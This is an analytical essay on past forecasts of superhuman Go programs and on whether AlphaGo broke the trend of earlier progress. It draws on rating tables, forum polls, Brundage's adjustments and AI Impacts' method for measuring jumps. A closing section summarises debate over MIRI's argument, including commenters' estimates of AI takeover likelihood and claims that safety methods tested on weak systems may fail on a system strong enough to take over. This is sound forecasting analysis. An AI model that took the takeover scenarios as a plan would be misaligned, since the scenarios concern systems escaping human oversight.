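| June 2011 | a forum member | better-than-human play | about 2021 | 5 years too late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | superhuman play | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | a program beats the world champion | about 2024 | 8 years too late |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | a program wins without a handicap | about 2024 | 8 years too late |
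| early 2015 | Michael Bowling | superhuman play | by 2020 | correct |

In 1997, two months after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the *New York Times* published a prediction by Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go but was not a Go programmer: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Talented children could easily beat the strongest programs at the time, according to a summary of the article in the American Go Association's *The Bob High Memorial Library*. The same library lists a 1998 article by David Mechner, a former insei (trainee professional), on the problems facing Go programmers. There were good reasons to expect the methods of the 1990s to fail, and they did, but nobody could tell from those reasons how long it would take to find a better method. Coulom and others found one in 2006.

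Expert opinion then changed quickly. In July 2007, the American Go Association's *World Go News* reported Martin Müller's view of "revolutionary" advances in computer Go. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, from mid-2014, Schaeffer, who had written game-playing programs since the 1980s, found it plausible that a program would beat the best players soon. Ten years earlier, he had not expected to see that in his lifetime. Schaeffer, Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto acknowledged in the article that progress had slowed in the previous few years, but they still believed, without giving a date, that better programs would eventually play as well as the best people.

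Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, was about right on when programs would beat the best Go players, but wrong about the method. He expected them to use the same kind of alpha-beta search that had worked in chess, and did not think that Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo used, would play a significant part. Hearn, who also reasoned from computing power, thought in 2008 that programs were still a long way from the best players, but that human superiority might not last if Moore's law continued. Coulom did not expect better hardware alone to be enough.

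Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave Zen's rank in fast games as 6 dan and the recent improvement as about one dan a year, and suggested that at this rate programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. But the leading programs were about five to five and a half ranks below Lee Sedol, so one dan a year would have closed the gap in five or six years. Professional grades are worth about a third of a stone each, but counting each of the nine as a full rank would give a figure close to ten years. Bostrom may have counted them that way, or may have expected the last few ranks to be harder.

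Just after Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, Coulom told *Wired* that he guessed a win without a handicap would take perhaps ten years, though he did not like to make predictions. Some people who knew how strong professionals were doubted that programs would ever catch up. Research by Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist, suggested a possible obstacle. He had found that players' moves in a given local position became more predictable as the players got stronger, until they approached professional level, and then became less predictable. Harré suspected that professionals were taking more account of the rest of the board. If so, programs might have needed another new method to get past that point.

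The first neural networks that predicted expert moves well appeared in December 2014 and prompted a much bolder forecast. That month, *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline, cited on the Chessprogramming wiki, saying that neural networks "look set to thrash" the best human players. The article was about Clark and Storkey's network, which played at about 4 to 5 kyu, more than ten ranks below a top professional. The forecast went far beyond the evidence, but AlphaGo beat Fan Hui only ten months later.

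A few weeks after that headline, Brundage asked Bowling at an AI conference how long it would be before a program played superhuman Go. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. Brundage does not record Bowling's reasons, so it is unclear whether the new networks influenced him.

### Two polls of Go players

Members of the forum Life in 19x19 voted twice on how soon a program would hold the next rank on KGS. A member called yoyoma started the first poll on 1 June 2011, when Zen had reached 5 dan, and the second on 14 March 2012, when Zen had reached 6 dan. Each poll stayed open for about a month.

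| Time to the next rank | Votes in 2011, for 6 dan | Votes in 2012, for 7 dan |
|---|---|---|
| less than 6 months | 4 | 1 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 15 | 10 |
| 1 to 2 years | 4 | 11 |
| 2 to 3 years | 3 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| more than 5 years | not offered | 2 |
| never | 2 | 0 |
| joke answer | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 27 |

Zen reached 6 dan after nine and a half months, which was within the interval that half the voters in the first poll had chosen. Four voters expected it sooner, and nine expected it later or never. In the second poll, 22 of the 27 voters expected 7 dan within two years, but it took almost four, and nobody had chosen the interval from three to five years.

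Only four voters in the second poll expected a wait of more than two years, which surprised yoyoma. Another member, hyperpape, recalled that a few years earlier many people had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall, which "just hasn't happened". Hyperpape wrote that even two years for the next rank would be a major slowdown, but Zen had just begun the longest pause in its record.

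Several members gave reasons to expect difficulty. One thought each further step would be harder than the last. Mike Novack thought progress might depend on another breakthrough to address the known weaknesses of MCTS. hyperpape found it hard to imagine such a program playing like a strong professional, and mentioned a move by the Japanese player Sakata whose value became clear only after a 21-move sequence. hyperpape still considered continued improvement the best short-term prediction but was doubtful about the longer term, which was a better forecast than most of the votes.

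The polls can't show what Go players in general believed, because only about 30 self-selected people voted in each, and both polls appeared under an announcement that a program had just improved. Each poll also covered only the next rank, so someone could vote for 7 dan within two years and still think programs wouldn't beat professionals for decades. Only one member in the 2011 thread estimated when programs would play better than humans, and that estimate was maybe ten years.

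### Extrapolation and intuition

Of the predictions that named a single year, Yamashita's was the most accurate. According to Brundage, Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength as of 2011 and found that programs would reach superhuman play in 2015. Brundage's source was a document on supercomputer Go in the American Go Association's library, apparently Peter Shotwell's *A Time Line of Supercomputer Go*, so this account of the prediction is at least second-hand.

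A simple calculation gives the same answer, though Yamashita may have done it differently. Zen was 5 dan on KGS in June 2011, and Wedd's rules equate a 9p with amateur 9 dan. At one dan a year, Zen would have gained the four ranks by 2015. But Zen had risen from 1 dan to 5 dan in a little over two years, and at that rate it would have reached 9 dan in 2013. The prediction therefore depended on how many years of data were used to estimate the trend.

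Yamashita's prediction was also less successful than its date suggests. By the end of 2015, Zen had gained only one of the four ranks it needed. AlphaGo, a new program from a much larger team, closed the gap. The prediction was about programs in general, so this result still counts in its favor. The long-term trend already included one change of method, in 2006, and anyone who extended the trend implicitly assumed that someone would find another when progress slowed. One successful prediction is little evidence that this assumption is usually safe.

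By May 2014, when Coulom made his estimate, the trend was harder to read:

- Zen's best KGS rank had risen by five dans in about five years. Extending that rate to 9 dan gives 2017.
- The best players in the world were about five ranks ahead of the programs. At the same rate, programs would have caught them in 2019.
- Zen had gained no new rank since March 2012. Extending the most recent two years gives no date at all.

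Brundage doubted that an extrapolation made in those years would have given a date ten or more years away. He is right if the extrapolation uses the five-year average, but someone who gave more weight to the recent results could reasonably have chosen a date well after 2019. Brundage also accepted that Yamashita would probably have revised his calculation if he had repeated it in early 2015.

In the March 2012 thread, one member predicted that a program playing slower games would reach 7 dan that September if progress stayed steady. Zen's slow account had reached 5 dan in January, so it would have had to gain two ranks in eight months, although the member described one dan a year as great progress in the same post. The member also hoped a program would be among the top 100 players on KGS within two years, but Zen first entered that list in January 2016.

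Both approaches can be compared on the match with Lee Sedol. In February 2016 Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics processors it used, then extended the line from two seconds of thinking time per move to the equivalent of five minutes. This gave a rating of about 3500, roughly equal to Lee's. To reach it from 3168, its best rating in the scaling study, AlphaGo needed to gain only 46 points per doubling of thinking time, since five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or 7.2 doublings. Brundage also expected the software to improve and gave AlphaGo a very good chance.

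In *Computer Go Using Deep Learning* (2016), written that same month, Takeshi Ito and Masakazu Muramatsu, who organised the UEC Cup, reasoned from the known faults of MCTS. They saw nothing in DeepMind's paper that would solve the old problems with complicated capturing races. They thought a strong opponent might expose these weaknesses, but did not predict a winner. AlphaGo won four of the five games. Brundage's method did better, but the version of AlphaGo that played Lee was new, so the match did not test the projected gain from thinking time alone.

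Brundage has argued that formal models and extrapolations beat intuition in forecasting technology, and his own later record gives some support. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for a set of AI predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Zero is perfect, and giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. Brundage did best where he could extend a series of numbers and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts. He made three predictions about average scores on Atari video games by extending past scores, and all three came true. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs, pointed out that they would have failed if researchers had used no more computing power than before. Extending past scores does not show whether researchers will add the computing power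 needed to continue the trend.

### Whether experts agreed on a decade

Silver and colleagues called a win over a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In January 2016, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many had predicted it would take at least another ten years, and quoted Fotland, who called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, quoted Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had not expected the result so soon, and Victoria Krakovna, who said that many experts had not expected it in the next decade.

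These comments are good evidence that the result surprised people in the field, but weaker evidence of what they would have predicted a year earlier, because the speakers knew the outcome and reporters had chosen whom to ask. Fotland and Rossi gave no date in these quotations, and the "many" experts are unnamed. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey expert opinion on the future of Go, and called the claim of a ten-year consensus "arguably based on cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

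Brundage gave other counterexamples besides Bowling. Before DeepMind's announcement, Brundage and others had said on Twitter that Coulom's pessimism was not justified. Alex Champandard reported that game AI experts at a gathering he attended about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. But Brundage chose these examples after the event too, so they show that experts disagreed, not how many took each side.

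The ten-year predictions were also made in different years, so Hsu's ended in 2017, the forum member's in 2021 and Coulom's in 2024. People may choose a round number when they think something is possible but can't see how it will happen. Only predictions made shortly before 2016 support the claim that AlphaGo was a decade early. Of the forecasters named here, only Coulom and Bostrom gave a ten-year estimate in 2014 or later.

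Coulom's opinion nevertheless deserves more weight than one vote in a poll. He had helped to invent MCTS, his program had beaten two 9p opponents with four stones, and he had measured how little faster hardware helped. Recent results also supported his view. Araki (2017), in *Two Information Engineering Approaches to Go*, says that programs hardly improved from about 2012 to 2015, and the handicap professionals gave them had stayed at four stones. Ito and Muramatsu wrote that people in Japan had similarly put the gap at three stones or more and thought an even-game win over a professional was about ten years away. They knew the leading programmers from their own tournament, so their account is the best evidence that specialists commonly held this view, although they too wrote after AlphaGo's win.

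That view had become harder to defend by the end of 2014. Ito and Muramatsu regarded the 2014 and 2015 papers on move-predicting networks as early signs of the coming advance, and other teams were already adding such networks to their programs. The value network was a bigger surprise, because programmers had thought it nearly impossible to build a good evaluation function for Go. Coulom made his estimate seven months before the first of those papers, and there is no record of a later estimate from him before the AlphaGo announcement.

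The forecasters also had to guess how much effort would go into the problem. In 2014 each of the leading programs was the work of one or two people, using at most a small cluster. According to computer-go.info, large corporate spending on Go began in early 2016, "and probably earlier but privately". Ten years may have been a reasonable estimate for Coulom and his usual rivals, who could not have known how many people and processors DeepMind was about to use.

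## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

AlphaGo surprised most specialists, but a surprising result can still lie close to the trend of earlier results. Writers who think AlphaGo broke the trend point to how quickly programs went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them. Critics reply that DeepMind had far more hardware and staff than its rivals, and that programs had been improving for decades.

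### The case for a break

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength", according to Brundage. Silver and colleagues report in their abstract that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. A lead of four or five ranks would produce a win rate between 99.5% and 99.9%, so this result is consistent with the lead that AlphaGo's handicap games suggest. But the win rate can't be used to determine whether the jump was sudden, because that depends on how fast programs had been improving before AlphaGo.

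Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the pace of progress in two ways. Programs took twenty years to get from losing to children who gave them large handicaps to beating any human, but only six months to get from having no wins over professionals to being "overwhelming world champion". The essay also discusses Grace's longer record, in which AlphaGo was a fairly big leap after years of gradual improvement.

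The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that a system with nineteen of the twenty key insights behind a newer system is not necessarily 95% as capable. In his view, AlphaGo added very little to existing technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". If he is right, AI in general could also go abruptly from modest to superhuman ability, even if every technical step were small.

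Most of AlphaGo's parts existed by the end of 2014. Like AlphaGo, Darkforest combined a network that predicted moves with MCTS, but it reached only 5 dan, so DeepMind's additions made a large difference. One question on Issawiki is whether progress inside DeepMind was sudden too. The published results suggest that at least some of it came in steps. The team's network of December 2014 won 11% of its games against Pachi without any search. By November 2015, a successor that had also trained against itself won 85%, a gain of 664 Elo points, or about three ranks, in eleven months.

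AlphaGo's partial versions also form a series of steps in strength. On 48 CPUs, its search had a rating of 1457 with neither network, 2416 with the policy network and 2890 with both. But DeepMind ran these tests after finishing the design, and they do not show how many designs the team had tried and dropped. The largest single step during development could therefore have been bigger than either of these.

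### Brundage's adjustments

Miles Brundage published his argument on 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol began. He considered AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui impressive, but slightly less so after allowing for hardware, data and effort. In his view, comparing Crazy Stone with the distributed AlphaGo mixes two separate records, the best result from a small team with a modest machine and the best result from a large team with a huge one.

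Brundage found no rival program that was then using more than about 36 CPUs. He described AlphaGo's largest cluster, with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, as significantly more power than any earlier Go program had reportedly used. The GPUs may justify that description, but the CPU count alone does not, since MoGo had 3,200 cores in 2008, when it played at about 1 kyu. Pachi had 1,280 cores a few years later. Their developers had shown that a very large machine was not enough without a better program.

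The adjustment for data is probably small. AlphaGo learned from millions of positions on KGS, but so did other networks, including Clark and Storkey's. Brundage wrote that nobody would know how much this collection contributed to AlphaGo's strength until DeepMind trained a version entirely through self-play. DeepMind later did this with AlphaGo Zero, which was far stronger than the original AlphaGo.

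Effort is a better explanation. Brundage put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people, while the leading rivals had each been written by one or two. A larger project could also do much more training. AlphaGo's networks trained on 50 GPUs for about 29 days in all, or 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the work of generating 30 million games for the value network. Darkforest's training took about 56 GPU-days. Brundage compared only the machines that programs used during play, so he could have made a stronger case.

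He also noted that rivals were improving again. Darkforest had gained two or three dans in a few months, and Zen19X had briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Zen19X's promotion would reduce AlphaGo's lead by about one rank. It is also evidence that, even without DeepMind, neural networks would have ended the pause of 2012 to 2015, though perhaps more slowly.

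One objection to all of these adjustments is that anyone who had to plan for the strength of the best program would have been just as unprepared for the jump, even if hardware and staff can explain it. Brundage partly accepted this, allowing that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance. But he argued that forecasters should have expected some gain above a trend set by small teams once a large company joined in. That advice is useful only to someone who knows, or can guess, that a company is about to join.

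Brundage also considered what would have happened if DeepMind had started at another time. The same algorithms probably could not have produced a superhuman program on the machines available ten or twenty years earlier, but with the faster hardware of ten or twenty years later, they might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one jump. On this view, the size of a jump depends partly on how long a workable method has gone untried while computers improve.

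### AlphaGo on one graphics processor

Brundage's most specific claim was that AlphaGo with a single GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. This can be checked against the ratings published by Silver and colleagues. The last column below converts each rating gap to ranks, at 230 Elo points per rank.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
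| AlphaGo with neither network | 48 | 0 | 1457 | −2.1 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 5.3 |

The claim is right about the single-GPU version, but the comparison is indirect. That version played only other versions of AlphaGo, at two seconds a move, while Crazy Stone had five seconds. The eight-GPU version has the same rating at both speeds, so DeepMind apparently used it to align the two rating lists. The single-GPU version's rating of 2181 therefore mainly reflects how far it was behind the eight-GPU version.

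The eight-GPU version won 96% of its games against the single-GPU version, which corresponds to a gap of 552 points, not the 709 in the ratings. Crazy Stone was probably about 155 points closer to AlphaGo than its rating implies, because games between related programs had exaggerated the rating gaps. Together these corrections put the single-GPU version between 100 and 250 points above Crazy Stone, or roughly half a rank to one rank. Zen19X could have been just as strong, as Brundage suspected.

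But the single-GPU machine was badly balanced, because the policy and value networks had to share one GPU. With eight GPUs, AlphaGo used two for the policy network and six for the value network. A second GPU was enough to put AlphaGo three and a half ranks above Crazy Stone. Two GPUs are a small fraction of the distributed version's hardware, and half as many as Tian and Zhu used to train Darkforest.

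Brundage thought Darkforest on equivalent hardware might be the best comparison with AlphaGo. On KGS, Darkforest used 44 GPUs, more than five times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, and was about as strong as Crazy Stone. It may have had fewer CPUs than AlphaGo, and the two never met in a published match, but a shortage of GPUs can't be the main reason Darkforest was weaker. Its lack of a value network is a more likely reason.

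Brundage overstated one result in the other direction, writing that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without MCTS. Silver and colleagues reported this for AlphaGo without playouts, which still searched the tree and used its value network to evaluate positions. Without any search, the policy network won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The search, the networks and the GPUs depended on one another, so none of them alone accounts for AlphaGo's lead.

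### The jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a way to compare jumps in very different technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures how many years early an advance arrived:

years ahead = (size of the advance ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last measurement.

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If a new invention now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which puts it 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result falls well outside any plausible continuation.

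Go is not among AI Impacts' case studies, so the table below is a new calculation that applies its method to the ranks estimated from matches and KGS. The calculation assumes that AlphaGo led the older programs by four ranks on one machine and by five in its distributed version. Because the older programs played in DeepMind's tournament, the time since the last measurement is close to zero.

| Earlier period | Ranks gained per year | AlphaGo's jump in years |
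|---|---|---|
| Zen on KGS, spring 2009 to March 2012 | 1.4 | 3 to 4 |
| Zen's average, 2009 to 2013 | about 1 | 4 to 5 |
| Best programs in matches, 1991 to 2015 | 0.65 | 6 to 8 |
| Zen on KGS, March 2012 to January 2016 | 0.25 | 16 to 20 |
| Handicaps against 9p opponents, 2012 to 2015 | 0 | no limit |

The match row covers progress from Goliath, at about 11½ kyu, to the programs of 2015, at about 5 dan. AlphaGo's jump equals at least ten years of earlier progress only if the earlier pace was below 0.4 to 0.5 of a rank a year. The pace was faster than that in every baseline that includes the fast years before 2012, and slower in both baselines that start in March 2012.

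The pause can also support the opposite conclusion, that AlphaGo was more a late return to the trend than a leap above it. If Zen had continued from 6 dan in March 2012 at one dan a year, it would have reached about 9.6 dan by October 2015. AlphaGo was four or five ranks above 6 dan, at 10 or 11, so by that measure it was between five months and a year and a half early. At Zen's faster pace of 1.4 ranks a year, it was not early at all.

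A baseline that covers both the fast years and the pause is more reasonable than one that covers only one of them. The slow rate on KGS depends on a single promotion, to 7 dan, which came three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and was reportedly due in part to neural networks. Go programs had also made a large jump before, when MCTS arrived and ratings on the 9×9 board rose by about 700 points within a year or so. Someone who knew this history could have considered another such jump plausible, so it is hard to call AlphaGo's jump robust even where it exceeds ten years of progress.

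For comparison, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and singles out a four-year jump in 2008. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes what seems to be the same jump as a little over five years, in 2007. AlphaGo's jump was about that size, assuming earlier progress of one dan a year. The two chess figures differ even though the data for chess are much better than for Go, which shows that the method leaves room for judgement.

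AI Impacts found jumps of ten years in 20 of the 38 technology trends it studied. But it had looked for technologies likely to contain such jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

AlphaGo's later progress is the stronger evidence of a break. By DeepMind's later ratings, it gained 595 points, or 2.6 ranks, in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Two years after the Fan Hui match, AlphaGo Zero was 2,041 points above the version that played it, a gain of between three and four and a half ranks a year, depending on how many points a handicap stone is worth. Games between related versions probably inflated these figures, but even half that rate would exceed the old average of one dan a year.

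AI Impacts found similar changes of pace in other fields. After physicists discovered a new superconductor in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Measuring only the first jump misses such a change. In Go, the jump over Crazy Stone may have equaled only four or five years of progress, but the new method also made further progress several times faster.

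### Thirty years or six months

Grace estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, from some time before 1987 until 2017. The 2017 date is based on AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May of that year. One short match does not prove that a program is stronger than its opponent, so Grace also used a later result. In October, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half of its games against him.

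That condition is easy to accept because Ke lost all three games, which would happen about once in 750 matches if the program had only an 11% chance in each. The match with Lee Sedol in March 2016 is a less certain end point. AlphaGo's 4–1 win is consistent with a true win rate of about 36% to 98%, and Lee was only about third in the world. But moving the end point from 2017 to 2016 makes little difference to a period of three decades.

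AI Impacts (2020) reports that chess programs took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman. In image classification, programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, used chess to question the idea that a machine with ordinary human ability would soon match the best humans. Chess programs beat better and better players for about four decades before one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

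Slate Star Codex's figures of 30 years and six months are both correct because they cover different parts of the scale. The table breaks down the later part of the climb, using approximate ranks from matches and KGS.

| Period | Change in strength | Ranks gained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to August 2008 | 11½ kyu to 1 kyu | 10½ | 17 years |
| August 2008 to January 2012 | 1 kyu to 5 dan | 5 | 3½ years |
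| January 2012 to September 2015 | about 5 dan throughout | 0 to 1 | 3½ years |
| October 2015 to March 2016 | about 5 dan to above Lee Sedol | at least 5 | 5 months |

Human players span nearly 40 ranks, from 30 kyu to the best professionals, and professionals occupy only the top two or three. A program improving by one rank a year would spend more than 35 years among amateurs and two or three years among professionals. AlphaGo passed through the professional range faster than that, but a program improving at this steady rate would also have spent only a short time there.

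Counting wins against professionals also makes steady progress look sudden. If each rank is worth 230 Elo points, a program that goes from three ranks weaker than a professional to three ranks stronger raises its share of wins in even games from about 2% to 98%. In a best-of-five match, going from one rank weaker to one rank stronger raises its chance of winning from 7% to 93%. So a program could gain one rank a year, lose to professionals for decades and then, within about two years, start winning nearly every match.

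This effect explains only part of the six-month story. The best earlier programs were about three ranks weaker than Fan Hui and at least five weaker than Lee Sedol. Improving by one dan a year, they would have needed more than five years to overtake Lee. A program overtook him a little over four years after Zen held 5 dan in slower games on KGS, and nearly all the improvement came at the end of that period.

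### Go in the debate of 2025 and 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, uses Go to argue that AI progress does not stop at human level. According to the piece, Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human.

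The claim about a year is correct if "match" means a whole series, since Lee Sedol won one game. But it is weak evidence of how far behind programs had been, because a program three ranks below a professional would almost never win a match. The three days were the time it took to train a finished design, and DeepMind needed two years to get to that design from the program that beat Fan Hui. Both facts support the view that programs can surpass human ability, but the record of ranks is better evidence of how fast a whole field approaches human ability.

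An earlier wording of *The Problem* went further, claiming that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One commenter on the essay called this false for Go, chess and several other tasks, and wrote that for Go it becomes mostly true only if the task is "beating one of the top 1000 human professionals". Another commenter cited AI Impacts for a milder claim, that AI typically crosses the human range within ten years and often within a few. For Go, the milder claim holds from about 1 kyu upwards but not from beginner level.

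A defender of the essay granted that progress in Go had taken about eight years, from MCTS programs in 2009 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, but suggested that, by a different test, programs might have gone instantly from being useless as training opponents to being better than any human. Another commenter disagreed. Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and some people trained with it. The commenter thought that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing to become professionals. Accounts that leave out the years from 2011 to 2015 therefore make progress look more discontinuous than it was.

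The ratings and matches largely support that correction, although the commenter was generous to put the programs at the level of "the strongest amateurs", since they lost two matches to Franz-Josef Dickhut. The commenter also thought Lee Sedol could have beaten the AlphaGo of October 2015. That seems right, since the program's rating was then about 350 points below Lee's, which implied it had an 11% chance of winning a game. But the missing years include both the intermediate programs that make the climb look gradual and the pause that makes AlphaGo look like a jump.

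The commenters cared about these years because of what they might imply for AI in general. One critic argued that if AI systems roughly as capable as people existed for several years before far more capable ones, researchers could study them and use them for safety work. The critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A reply defending the essay questioned whether three years would change the conclusion. Another argued that safety methods tested on weak systems might fail on the first system strong enough to take over.

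Go is limited evidence for either position. Its intermediate programs gave hobbyists entertainment and practice but could not do research. Issawiki attributes a related point to the economist Robin Hanson, who compares Go to a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks. A LessWrong commenter added that if there had been much money in Go, strong programs would have appeared earlier and the steps between them would have taken longer. That is plausible, given how small the teams were before DeepMind, but nobody can test it.

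For the tenth anniversary of the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) revived a simpler account, writing in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had beaten a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". DeepMind's 2016 paper had made a similar claim about beating a professional at all. Hassabis did not name the experts or date their predictions, and he did not mention Zen, Crazy Stone or any other earlier Go program. The article also quotes Lee calling AlphaGo a "definitive preview of the AI era", a remark ITPro repeated in its anniversary coverage.

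Hassabis attributed AlphaGo's importance mainly to its methods, which DeepMind later adapted for mathematics and for its Gemini models. According to Conn, the AI researcher Bart Selman similarly said in January 2016 that AlphaGo was a more significant advance in AI technique than Deep Blue, but a lesser one in absolute performance because it had not yet beaten the best human. A method can be important without putting performance many years ahead of the trend. For example, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years of progress from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped convince researchers to use deep learning for images.
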